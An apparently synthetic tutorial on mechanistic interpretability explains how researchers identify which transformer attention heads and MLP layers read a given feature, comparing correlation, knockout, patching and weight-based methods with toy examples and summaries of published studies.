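# Finding which attention heads and MLP layers read a feature: correlation and knockout methods

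## What it means for a component to read a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of neural networks carry out their computations. In language models, some of its findings are about information. Partway through its computation, a model may hold an internal trace of the fact that the text is in French, or that the next word should be a name. Researchers call such a trace a *feature* and can now extract millions of them. Other findings are about components, the parts of the model that take in numbers and put out other numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable the model uses.

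Finding which components use a given feature is harder than finding either the feature or the components. A feature cannot affect the output unless a later part of the model uses it, however easily an outside observer can detect it.

### The residual stream and the parts that share it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The heads carry information from one token position to another, while the MLP layer works on each position separately.

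Neither kind of part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from it through a linear projection and adds its output to it through another. At any depth, the stream at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum:

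$$x_i = \text{embedding of token } i + \sum_{\text{earlier components } c} \text{output}_c(i)$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, the input of every component splits exactly into contributions from the components before it, as Wang (2026) explains in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*.

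An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with one weight vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, scales a second weight vector by the output, and adds it to the stream. A neuron is simpler than a head because it has a single input direction.

### Features as directions

Most of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a feature as a direction, or a small subspace, in its activations. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If $d$ is the feature's direction and $f_i$ is its strength at position $i$, the residual stream $x_i$ at that position is $f_i d$ plus everything else the stream carries.

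The quickest way to get $d$ is to average the stream over texts that have some property, average it again over texts that lack it, and subtract. A linear classifier trained to detect the property (a probe) supplies another candidate, the vector of its weights. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels at all. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

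$$z_k = \sigma(e_k \cdot x + b_k), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k z_k d_k + b'$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the $z_k$ to zero on any given input. The encoder vector $e_k$ controls when feature $k$ fires and how strongly. The decoder vector $d_k$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a feature consists of both vectors, not just the decoder vector, because the two can carry different information. For example, in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they found many features whose encoder vectors align with coherent groups of input tokens, but almost none whose decoder vectors align with coherent groups of output tokens.

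The decoder vector $d_k$ is the one to use when looking for components that read a feature, because the encoder is the researcher's tool and not part of the language model. A later head receives only the residual stream, which contains the term $z_k d_k$ if the SAE is right. SAEs are only approximately right, since they leave part of each activation unexplained, between 1 and 15% of the variance in one set of measurements that Ferrando and colleagues cite.

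A component *writes* a feature if its output adds to the residual stream along the feature's direction $d$. A component *reads* a feature if changing only the feature in that component's input changes what the component does.

Changing one feature and nothing else is difficult. Models appear to hold more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so feature directions overlap, and changing one feature slightly changes those that overlap with it. Transformers also normalise the stream to a standard size before each component receives it, so removing one feature slightly magnifies all the others. Researchers often treat the rescaling factor as fixed, which keeps the arithmetic linear and leaves only the feature to vary.

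### Three ways for a head to read

A head takes its input through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and adds its output through a fourth, $W_O$. At position $i$, the head computes the following.

1. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and, for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. It scores each position by a dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query (64 in GPT-2 small).
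3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one over $j$.
4. The head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$.

A head can read a feature of strength $f$ and direction $d$ in three ways. In *query reading*, the feature sits at position $i$ and adds $f\,(W_Q d)\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to the score of each position $j$, which can change where the head attends. A softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so the feature has an effect only if $(W_Q d)\cdot k_j$ differs between positions. In *key reading*, the feature sits at an earlier position $j$ and adds $f\,q_i\cdot(W_K d)/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to that position's score, so the position receives more or less attention. In *value reading*, the feature adds $A_{ij} f\, W_O W_V d$ to the head's output as part of the content the head copies, without changing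 the attention weights.

One head can read different features through its query, key and value inputs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. At the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after an earlier "dream". The largest contribution on the query side comes from a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the largest on the key side comes from a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The value side carries only a feature for the line break, and the head's output raises the chance that the model produces a line break. Someone who removed the vowel-sound features from the value input alone would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that the head ignores sound.

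Luger and colleagues got those contributions by arithmetic. The score is linear in the query-side stream and linear in the key-side stream, so if an SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_a \sum_b z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\, (W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

The leftover terms come from biases and SAE error. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed this decomposition in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It implies that the head reads feature $b$ at position $j$ through its keys only when the querying position holds some feature that pairs with it, so a head may read a feature on one prompt but not on another.

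Kamath and colleagues also intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues with "Sally" when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". They picked the heads that carried most of the relevant information, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in those heads' query-key computation. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. Because every other component still received the features, the result is strong evidence that at least one of the chosen heads reads them on the key side, but it does not show that every head in the group does.

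Reading is also a matter of degree. In GPT-2 small, $W_Q$ maps 768 dimensions to 64, so at least 704 dimensions of the input have no effect on a head's query. A random direction almost never lies entirely within those dimensions. On average, about a twelfth of its squared length lies in the 64 dimensions that do affect the query. By the definition, nearly every head therefore reads nearly every feature a little, so a useful map needs a standard for how much is more than chance.

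### Readers and writers

Many published maps from features to heads show which heads write a feature, not which heads read it. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) represent a concept by a vector, which can be an SAE decoder vector, and compute the cosine similarity between that vector and each head's output, averaged over texts that express the concept. The highest-scoring heads form the concept's "module". In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model with 208 heads, five heads stood out for the feature "French", all in the later layers. Multiplying those five heads' outputs by −1 cut the share of French answers to a set of French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%.

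That is good causal evidence about what a head writes. The score compares the concept vector with the head's output and doesn't use $W_Q$, $W_K$ or the head's input. A head could score high by reading French features at earlier positions and copying them forward, or by reading something else, such as an instruction about which language to use, and producing the French direction from that.

Two other recent methods also work from outputs. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) rank heads by how similar their outputs are across prompts that share a concept. A high rank shows that a head's output carries the concept, but not that the head writes it along a known direction or reads it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) splits concept vectors into the contributions of attention and MLP blocks, which also describes writing rather than reading.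 It shows that a block can write either along or against a concept direction. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks 8 to 21 push against the concept direction they receive, and those from 22 onwards push along it.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) measures reading and writing separately. For reading, it measures how much a concept direction raises a head's attention scores. For writing, it measures how strongly concept signal entering the head comes out along the concept direction. It compares both results with those for 5,000 random directions. In every model tested, each concept had at least one head that passed both tests, and the median was six. Some heads therefore both read and write a feature, but each claim needed its own measurement.

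Another of Luger and colleagues' cases shows the practical difference. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head at the word "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended heavily to an unremarkable "a" much earlier in the text. An earlier head had attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at the "a", which the later head then read on its key side. An output-based map of "Zambia" would list the earlier head, but the later head is the one whose behaviour depends on the feature. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement, in which one head's output feeds another head's keys, K-composition; Q-composition and V-composition are the counterparts for queries and values.

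### Two heads and two features

A small invented model shows why many reasonable measurements fail to identify the component that reads a feature. Let $f$ be 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 when it contains accented letters and 0 otherwise. Each is present in half of all texts. Both are present in 45% of texts and both are absent in another 45%, so their correlation is $(0.45 - 0.25)/0.25 = 0.8$. The residual stream holds them along two perpendicular directions. By construction, head A reads only $f$ and outputs $2f$, while head B reads only $g$ and outputs $3g$. The model's score for replying in French is the sum of the two outputs.

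| Measurement | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the head's output with $f$, all texts | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy of guessing $f$ from the output, all texts | 100% | 90% |
| Fall in score when $f$ is present and the output becomes zero | 2 | 2.7 |
| The same, with the head's average output put in instead | 1 | 1.2 |
| The same, with the output from a text without $f$ | 2 | 2.4 |
| Change in output after removing $f$ from this head's input | 2 | 0 |

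The first two rows are *correlational* evidence. They show whether a component's activity varies with the feature, and B's does, because accents and French occur together. A component identified this way is only a candidate reader.

Rows three to five change the model while it runs. A *knockout*, or ablation, replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures how the behaviour changes. Zero ablation substitutes zeros, mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation substitutes its output on some other input (on average, in this model, resampling from all texts gives the same figures as mean ablation). All of them test whether the behaviour depends on the component's output. The score depends on B more than on A, since B outputs 3 in nine out of ten French texts, an average of 2.7. The knockout correctly measures B's importance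 to the score when the text is French, but it would be a mistake to report this as B's sensitivity to French.

*Patching*, as in row five, replaces an activation with the one recorded on another chosen input. It measures how much of the difference between the two inputs passes through that activation. Patching B with its output from a non-French text still worsens the model's performance by 2.4, because most such texts lack accents too. Using a French text and a non-French text that both have accents would fix this. Patching A would then worsen performance by 2, and patching B would not worsen it at all. But an experimenter can only build that pair after thinking of accents, and in a real model nobody has a list of everything that tends to accompany a feature.

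The last row, *single-input removal*, needs no such list. It subtracts $f d$ from what one component receives, while every other component still receives it. This directly tests whether the component meets the definition of reading, and it is the only one of the six rows in which A and B differ.

*Weight-based* evidence would also give the right answer here, without running the model, because each head takes its input along one known direction and B's is perpendicular to $d$. Real heads are harder to judge this way. Wang, who scores every possible connection in a model from its weights alone, describes the result as showing which connections the weights permit, rather than which ones the model uses when it runs. For example, a head can have the right key matrix for a feature but never encounter that feature together with a matching query.

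The more common experiment is to remove $f$ from the whole stream, for every component at once, and Liu and Deng use it to test whether SAE features matter. In the toy model this lowers the score by 2, so something reads $f$. But whole-stream removal can also change the outputs of components that don't read $f$. If we add a later head C that takes in A's output along a third direction and adds half of it to the score again, removing $f$ from the whole stream lowers the score by 3 and changes the outputs of both A and C. C does not read $f$, however, because subtracting $f$ from C's input alone has no effect.

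Head C also makes A's direct effect differ from its total effect. The *direct effect* on a French text is the 2 that A contributes to the score itself, with all later components held as they were. The *total effect*, which an ordinary knockout measures, is 3 because C is free to respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction for language models in *The Hydra Effect* and measured both quantities for every layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. In most layers the two were poorly correlated, and the direct effect was usually larger, even though a knockout removes a layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers. This is partly because later components can compensate for a knockout. Neither measurement shows which feature in the component's input was responsible.

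### A ladder of claims

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, orders the claims one can make about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Decodability means that a classifier can recover the feature from the component's activations. An intervention effect means that changing the component changes the behaviour more than the same change to comparable components would. A specific causal contribution also requires that the effect be particular to the behaviour in question, rather than a result of general damage to the model. Huang classes the paper's own knockouts of GPT-2 heads as evidence of intervention effects. Establishing a mechanistic role, meaning what the component computes, would take further evidence, such as patching, analysis of how the component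 depends on its input, and interventions along particular directions.

Head B meets every criterion on this ladder that head A does, except the top one. It correlates with French, a classifier can decode French from it, and knocking it out lowers the French score more than knocking out A does. If B affects only that score, its contribution may well be specific too. The heads differ in what they respond to, which matters only at the top rung. Reading is a link between a feature and a component, but the lower rungs concern the link between a component and a behaviour. Even a well-controlled knockout can't establish that a component reads a feature, because it changes the component's output and doesn't test how the component responds to its input.

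Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a compatible argument in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a coarser scale, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level is not enough to justify claims at the next. For example, a probe may be able to decode from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, but this does not show that the layer computes the refusal. Correlation and decodability both belong to the lowest level, association, which is a reason not to treat a very accurate probe as halfway to a causal result. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to measure and the class of interventions that would reveal it. For reading, the quantity is the change in one component's behaviour, and the intervention is a change in one feature of its input.

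Even the right intervention only shows how a component behaves on the inputs tested. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, so that "776" attends back to the "1" of "1776". Attention patterns and feature contributions on individual examples both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

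## Finding candidate readers by correlation

Researchers usually begin the search for readers with correlation because it takes little compute. They run the model normally, record the activity of a feature and every component on the same text, and look for components whose activity rises and falls with the feature's. One pass over the text covers every head and neuron. The components they find are candidate readers to test with interventions.

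### The procedure

1. *Choose the text.* The feature should occur often and in varied surroundings, and the text should also include similar passages that lack it. It helps to set some whole documents aside now, for checking the ranking later.
2. *Record the feature's strength at every token.* This can be the SAE activation $z_k$ or the dot product of the residual stream with $d$. It should come from the stream just before the component under study. A later measurement includes whatever the component itself wrote, which can make a writer look like a reader.
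3. *Choose what to record from each component.* A neuron's activation is already a single number. A head or an MLP layer outputs a vector, so the researcher has to reduce it to a number, such as its length or its dot product with some output direction.
4. *Correlate the two series.* The usual measure is Pearson's $r$, which runs from −1 to 1.
5. *Rank the components by the size of $r$, ignoring its sign.* A component can read a feature and respond by going quiet.

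For feature strengths $f_n$ and component recordings $y_n$ at tokens $n = 1, \dots, N$, with averages $\bar f$ and $\bar y$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (f_n - \bar f)(y_n - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (f_n - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}}$$

Negative correlations are worth keeping because suppression is common. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found that more than a quarter of the features written by individual first-layer heads in GPT-2 small had an "absence rule", in which one earlier token blocks the head's usual response to another. To illustrate, they describe a head that promotes "English" when "speaks" follows the name of a Canadian city, but not when the city is Montreal.

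### Matching a head across positions

An MLP layer's output at a token can go straight into the formula alongside the feature's strength at that token. This doesn't work for a head. A head that writes at position $t$ takes its content from source positions $s$ at or before $t$, so the feature and its effect often sit on different tokens. If the stream at $s$ is $f_s d + r_s$, where $r_s$ is everything other than the feature, the head's output at $t$ is

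$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} f_s\Big) W_O W_V d \;+\; \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} W_O W_V r_s$$

As content, the feature affects the head's output only through the sum in brackets, which adds up the feature's strength at each source position, weighted by the attention that position receives. This sum, written $F_t$, is the quantity to compare with the head's output at $t$. Friedman and colleagues write out the same sum for all SAE features at once, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a similar decomposition to trace a feature back through a head to its source positions.

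Suppose a text has four tokens and the feature has strength 5 on the second and 0 elsewhere. At the fourth token, a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the second token and the rest on the first. At every other token, it attends only to the first. Then $F_t$ is 0, 0, 0, 4. If the head copies the feature, its output follows the same series, so its correlation with $F_t$ is 1. Comparing the output with the feature's strength at the same token instead gives a correlation of −0.33, which might lead a researcher to discard the head even though it reads the feature.

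$F_t$ is computed with the attention weights taken as given, so it can only reveal value reading. We can look for key reading by comparing $f_s$ with the attention that position $s$ receives, and for query reading by comparing $f_t$ with how the head spreads its attention from $t$.

$F_t$ can also mislead because it contains the head's own attention weights. When the text contains nothing they respond to, many heads keep most of their attention on the first token and output little. When attention moves to ordinary words, both the output and $F_t$ tend to grow, whatever those words are. Shuffling the feature's strengths among the tokens of a text and recomputing $F_t$ shows how much of the correlation comes from this shift in attention.

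### Attention weights, classifiers and similarity

The oldest score for a head is the share of its attention that goes to token pairs with a given property. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) applies it to models of protein sequences, counting only strong attention links and comparing the proportion that have the property with how common the property is overall. In one head, 45% of the strong links joined amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein. This score needs no feature direction and suits finding heads that read a feature through their keys.

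But a head may favour certain positions for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined tokens that draw attention from the whole sentence in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Nearly all were the markers that BERT's input format adds at the start of a text and between its segments, although the researchers had expected tokens that carry linguistic features.

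A head's attention weights also don't show what it copies. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage from which the model must infer the answer "Yuki". One head puts 0.30 of its attention on the phrase but adds nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while the other puts only 0.08 there and raises that logit strongly. The paper's score multiplies the attention weight by how much the copied content raises the answer's logit.

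To see what the second factor adds, they ranked heads with and without it and knocked out the top 50 in each ranking. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the answer score on 800 held-out trials fell to 0.077 with the full ranking and to 0.346 with the attention-only ranking. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, however, knocking out the heads from the attention-only ranking did more damage. The full score measures writing, so it doesn't identify readers either. For someone looking for key readers, the head that attends at 0.30 may be the more interesting of the two.

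To use the whole output vector, a researcher can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from a head's output, then rank heads by the probe's accuracy on new text. A probe can detect a feature that a head writes along an unexpected direction, which a single dot product would miss. However, the feature may already have been easy to predict from the head's input. Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a particle-physics model in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. A probe could tell the two classes apart with an AUC of 0.918 from the input embeddings, before any head had run, and 0.977 after the last attention layer over particles. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.) Accuracy on a head's output therefore means little without the accuracy on its input for comparison.

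Representational similarity analysis compares a head's outputs across prompts, without needing a direction or a classifier. *Causality ≠ Invariance* applies it to 1,050 prompts that cover seven concepts in three formats. For each head, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then compute the rank correlation between these similarities and a table that holds 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs. Mixing formats within each concept makes it harder for a head to score well by tracking the format.

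The score is still weak evidence of whether the model uses what the head encodes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads by similarity and the top 20 by patching did not overlap, and the two top 100s shared six heads. Judging by its subtitle, "Not the Ones that Compute", *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* reached a similar result for heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity.

### Common causes and features that occur together

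Two quantities can correlate because something else drives both. For example, a feature for the closing lines of a letter fires late in a text, and some heads spread their attention more widely as the text gets longer. The feature will correlate with how widely such a head spreads its attention, even if the head doesn't read the feature. A head may also read a different feature that usually accompanies the one under study. Head B in the toy model, for example, reads accented letters and so correlates with French.

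If the researcher can name and measure the other variable $g$, *partial correlation* removes its linear influence from both series before comparing them:

$$r_{fy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{fy} - r_{fg}\, r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{fg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

In the toy model, French and accents correlate at 0.8. Suppose both heads are now slightly noisy, so that each correlates at 0.9 with the feature it reads and at 0.72 with the other. When we control for accents, head A's partial correlation with French is 0.78 and head B's is exactly 0.

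The correction works this well only because the accents are measured perfectly. If the available measure of accents correlates at 0.9 with the true accents, head B still has a partial correlation of 0.34 with a feature it doesn't read. SAE activations are also imperfect measures, so some confounding will usually remain. Partial correlation also can't correct for a variable that nobody recorded.

### Rare features, repeated tokens and thousands of heads

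Many SAE features are rare. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 tokens contains about ten cases, and one unusual passage can determine the correlation. Rarity also limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose a head responds every time the feature appears, but also to nine other things that are equally common. If each response is either on or off, the head's correlation with the feature can't exceed about 0.32.

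The usual remedy is to collect positive cases deliberately. To test rules that predict when a head's output feature fires, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 text prefixes where it was strongest and 100 random prefixes where it was zero, then split them into training and evaluation halves. This gives enough positives, but it leaves out weak activations and makes the feature look far more common than it is. Suppose a rule flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. About 95% of the cases it flags in a balanced sample are real positives, but the share drops below 2% in natural text if the feature occurs once in 1,000 tokens.

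Tokens from the same text are not independent samples either. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 tokens from each of 100 texts, and both the feature "French" and the head's activity are nearly constant within a text. The usual 5% test for 100,000 independent samples would accept any correlation above 0.006. But there are only about 100 independent samples, so the threshold should be about 0.2. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) therefore tests whether a head's role holds consistently across input sequences, rather than pooling all their tokens. A researcher can also shuffle the feature's recordings between whole texts many times and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as large.

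Testing many heads also produces false positives. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all, so at a 5% threshold about 256 would pass by chance even if none were related to the feature. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00001. *BERTology Meets Biology* applies this correction across heads.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that correlations can pass a significance test even in a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. In the paper's own experiment, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and correlated its activations with whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the 5% threshold. A probe also predicted the sentiment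 better than chance, since even a random network preserves some information about its input. Correcting for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations, but not results that are well above chance and no better than a random network's. For those, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights.

Even with a sound threshold, the heads at the top of a ranking tend to have overstated correlations. With 100 independent texts and 5,120 unrelated heads that vary independently, the best head would reach a correlation of nearly 0.4 by chance. On held-out texts, its correlation would fall to around zero. For knockouts, Huang likewise asks for matched controls on data that was not used to choose the heads.

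Held-out text does not remove confounding, however, because Head B will correlate with French just as well in a new batch of ordinary French texts. Detecting the confounding requires text that lacks the usual association, such as French typed without accents.

### Four features in a particle-physics classifier

Rai and Ganguly's study compares correlations with an intervention on the same features. Their model is a small transformer with 16 heads that attend between particles. It classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they came from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons. Its attention scores have an extra term:

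$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + U_{ij}\right)$$

A small network computes $U_{ij}$ from four features of each pair of particles: the logarithms of their angular separation $\Delta$, the relative momentum $k_T = \min(p_i, p_j)\,\Delta$, the momentum share $z = \min(p_i, p_j)/(p_i + p_j)$, and the squared mass $m^2$. Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the particles' momenta perpendicular to the beam. Because these features are explicit inputs, there is no need to check whether an SAE has found them correctly.

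Rai and Ganguly correlated attention weights with each feature over all pairs of particles in 2,000 jets. They report the results for four heads (L0H1 is head 1 in layer 0):

| Feature of the pair | L0H1 | L0H2 | L1H0 | L1H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mass, $\ln m^2$ | −0.43 | +0.50 | +0.44 | +0.45 |
| Relative momentum, $\ln k_T$ | −0.30 | +0.38 | +0.25 | +0.32 |
| Angular separation, $\ln \Delta$ | −0.48 | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
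| Momentum share, $\ln z$ | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.20 |

L0H1 favours pairs that are close together and light. The other three favour heavy pairs, which are typical of a heavy particle's decay. L0H1 and L0H2 favour opposite kinds of pairs even though their average outputs are nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.92), so grouping heads by output similarity would have put them together.

Rai and Ganguly then set each feature to zero for every pair and ran the model again. Zeroing $\ln k_T$ had the largest effect, changing the average logit difference between the two classes by 4.44. Zeroing $\ln z$ changed it by 2.69. The direction of these effects is unclear, because they describe a positive change as damage in the first case and a slight improvement in the second. They give no figures for the other two features, but both must have had a smaller effect than $\ln k_T$.

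The two rankings therefore differ on which feature matters most. The mean absolute correlation across the four heads is 0.46 for $\ln m^2$, 0.31 for $\ln k_T$, 0.23 for $\ln \Delta$ and 0.20 for $\ln z$. The feature with the largest causal effect isn't the strongest correlate of any of the four heads, and $\ln z$, the weakest correlate on average, still has a substantial effect. The rankings match better for individual heads, as zeroing $\ln m^2$ changed the attention of the heads that favour heavy pairs more than that of L0H1.

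The features' overlap may explain part of the disagreement. For light particles at small angles, $m^2 \approx k_T^2\,(1-z)/z$, so $\ln m^2$ is nearly a function of the other two. A head that used only $k_T$ and $z$, favouring high values of one and low values of the other, would also correlate with mass, perhaps more strongly than with either feature it used. The three heads that favour heavy pairs show this pattern of signs. Rai and Ganguly did not test this explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, they remove the confounding influence of jet mass from two measures of a jet's shape and find that the model still encodes one better than the other, but they did not make a similar correction to the attention correlations.

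Setting $\ln z$ to zero sets $z$ to 1, but $z$ can never exceed one half, so the model received a value that could not have occurred in training. The same $U_{ij}$ feeds all four attention layers over particles, so the change in the final score shows that something in the model uses $k_T$, but not which head reads it.

A head's correlation with a feature can also depend on the choice of data. Rai and Ganguly correlated attention with how much each pair of particles contributes to three-particle structure in the jet. For L0H2, the correlation was 0.49 in top-quark jets and 0.28 in the others, so a single figure for the head would depend on the proportion of each in the sample.

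### Heads that respond to content or to abstraction

A researcher can change one thing in a prompt at a time instead of relying on the natural mix of examples. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) did this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* to find out why language models make human-like mistakes about everyday situations. One prompt begins "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." Changing "painting" to "mountain" alters the content but not the correct answer, while changing "North" to "South" alters both the abstract relation and the correct answer.

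They selected heads by patching rather than by correlation. A head's content score is the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers when the head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt with different content. Its abstraction score is the change when the replacement comes from a prompt with a different relation. They averaged each score over three variants of every prompt and ranked heads by the difference between the two scores. To cover many models with less computation, they estimated the patching effects from each head's direct contribution to the answer logits, so a head that affects the answer only through later components would score poorly.

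Studdiford and Lupyan used correlation after selecting the heads. They trained linear probes on the heads' outputs to predict how accurately people had answered each prompt, and tested each probe on a prompt left out of its training data. In Gemma-4-12B, content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than abstraction-sensitive heads did, however many heads the probes used.

They then zeroed increasing numbers of each kind of head, and equal numbers of random heads, with five random draws for each number. Zeroing content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match between the model's answers and people's. Zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than zeroing random heads did. The pattern also held across the 15 models they examined together.

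Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) zeroed the six highest-scoring heads in a detector of prompt-injection attacks, and its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell by at most 0.015. Without a figure for zeroing six random heads, it's hard to tell whether that is a large drop.

Studdiford and Lupyan's random-head controls show that removing just any heads doesn't do the same damage. But they matched the controls by number of heads, not by layer. In Gemma-4-12B, content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and early damage can affect every later layer. Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did, so some of the lost resemblance to people may reflect general damage.

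The scores identify heads whose contribution to the answer depends on content, but not the particular feature each head reads, which a map of readers also needs. "Painting" and "mountain" differ in size, distance, setting and much else, and by the middle of the model a head's whole input may have changed.

### Broad text and narrow prompts

Controlled prompts make confounds easier to handle, but they can give a misleading picture of what a head does in general. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine heads' general behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text and which features contribute to each attention link.

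The early head that links the two tokens of a year was already known for helping to measure line width, which the model uses to predict line breaks. On broad text it also links the pieces of long words. Its query, key and output activations form separate clusters for the three behaviours. A study of line breaks alone would correctly find that the head correlates with line-width features, but would miss the other two behaviours. Using broad text would mix all three and weaken the correlation with each. Clustering the examples first and correlating within each cluster would avoid some of these problems, although Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, not as a test.

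Another head seems to find earlier content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, in settings that include multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue. It had looked like a specialist in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label, but none of the broad-text examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The features that mark the relevant content differ between settings and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A correlation study on multiple-choice questions would find only one of these features. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, though they are not fully convinced.

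Ready-made scores can be too narrow in the same way. The induction score, a common measure for heads that continue repeated text, averages a head's attention over exact repeats of a token. It works well for early heads that copy literally but doesn't capture looser matching, such as the rhyming head's link between "gleam" and "dream".

A third head has the reverse problem. Its pattern is obvious in controlled prompts but hard to see elsewhere. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one did not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's query for a country points away from its keys for that country's cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is roughly perpendicular to its keys for other cities. So a feature for French cities lowers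 attention from "France" but has little effect on attention from "Spain". The feature's correlation with attention, averaged over every querying token, could be close to zero even though the head reads it. On broad text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

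## Finding candidate readers in the weights

A head's weights stay the same even when its behavior changes from one text to the next, so a researcher can inspect them without choosing any text. The researcher multiplies the feature's direction by the matrices through which the head takes its input, then checks whether the result is larger than for other directions. Like correlation, this method finds only candidate readers, but it goes wrong in different ways.

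### Projecting a feature through a head

Suppose $d$ has length 1. Then $W_K d$ is what the feature adds to a head's key per unit of strength. Some heads have larger matrices than others, so raw lengths are not comparable between heads. Dividing the squared length by its average over random directions fixes this:

$$R_K(d) = \frac{\lVert W_K d\rVert^2}{\lVert W_K\rVert_F^2 \,/\, d_{\text{model}}}$$

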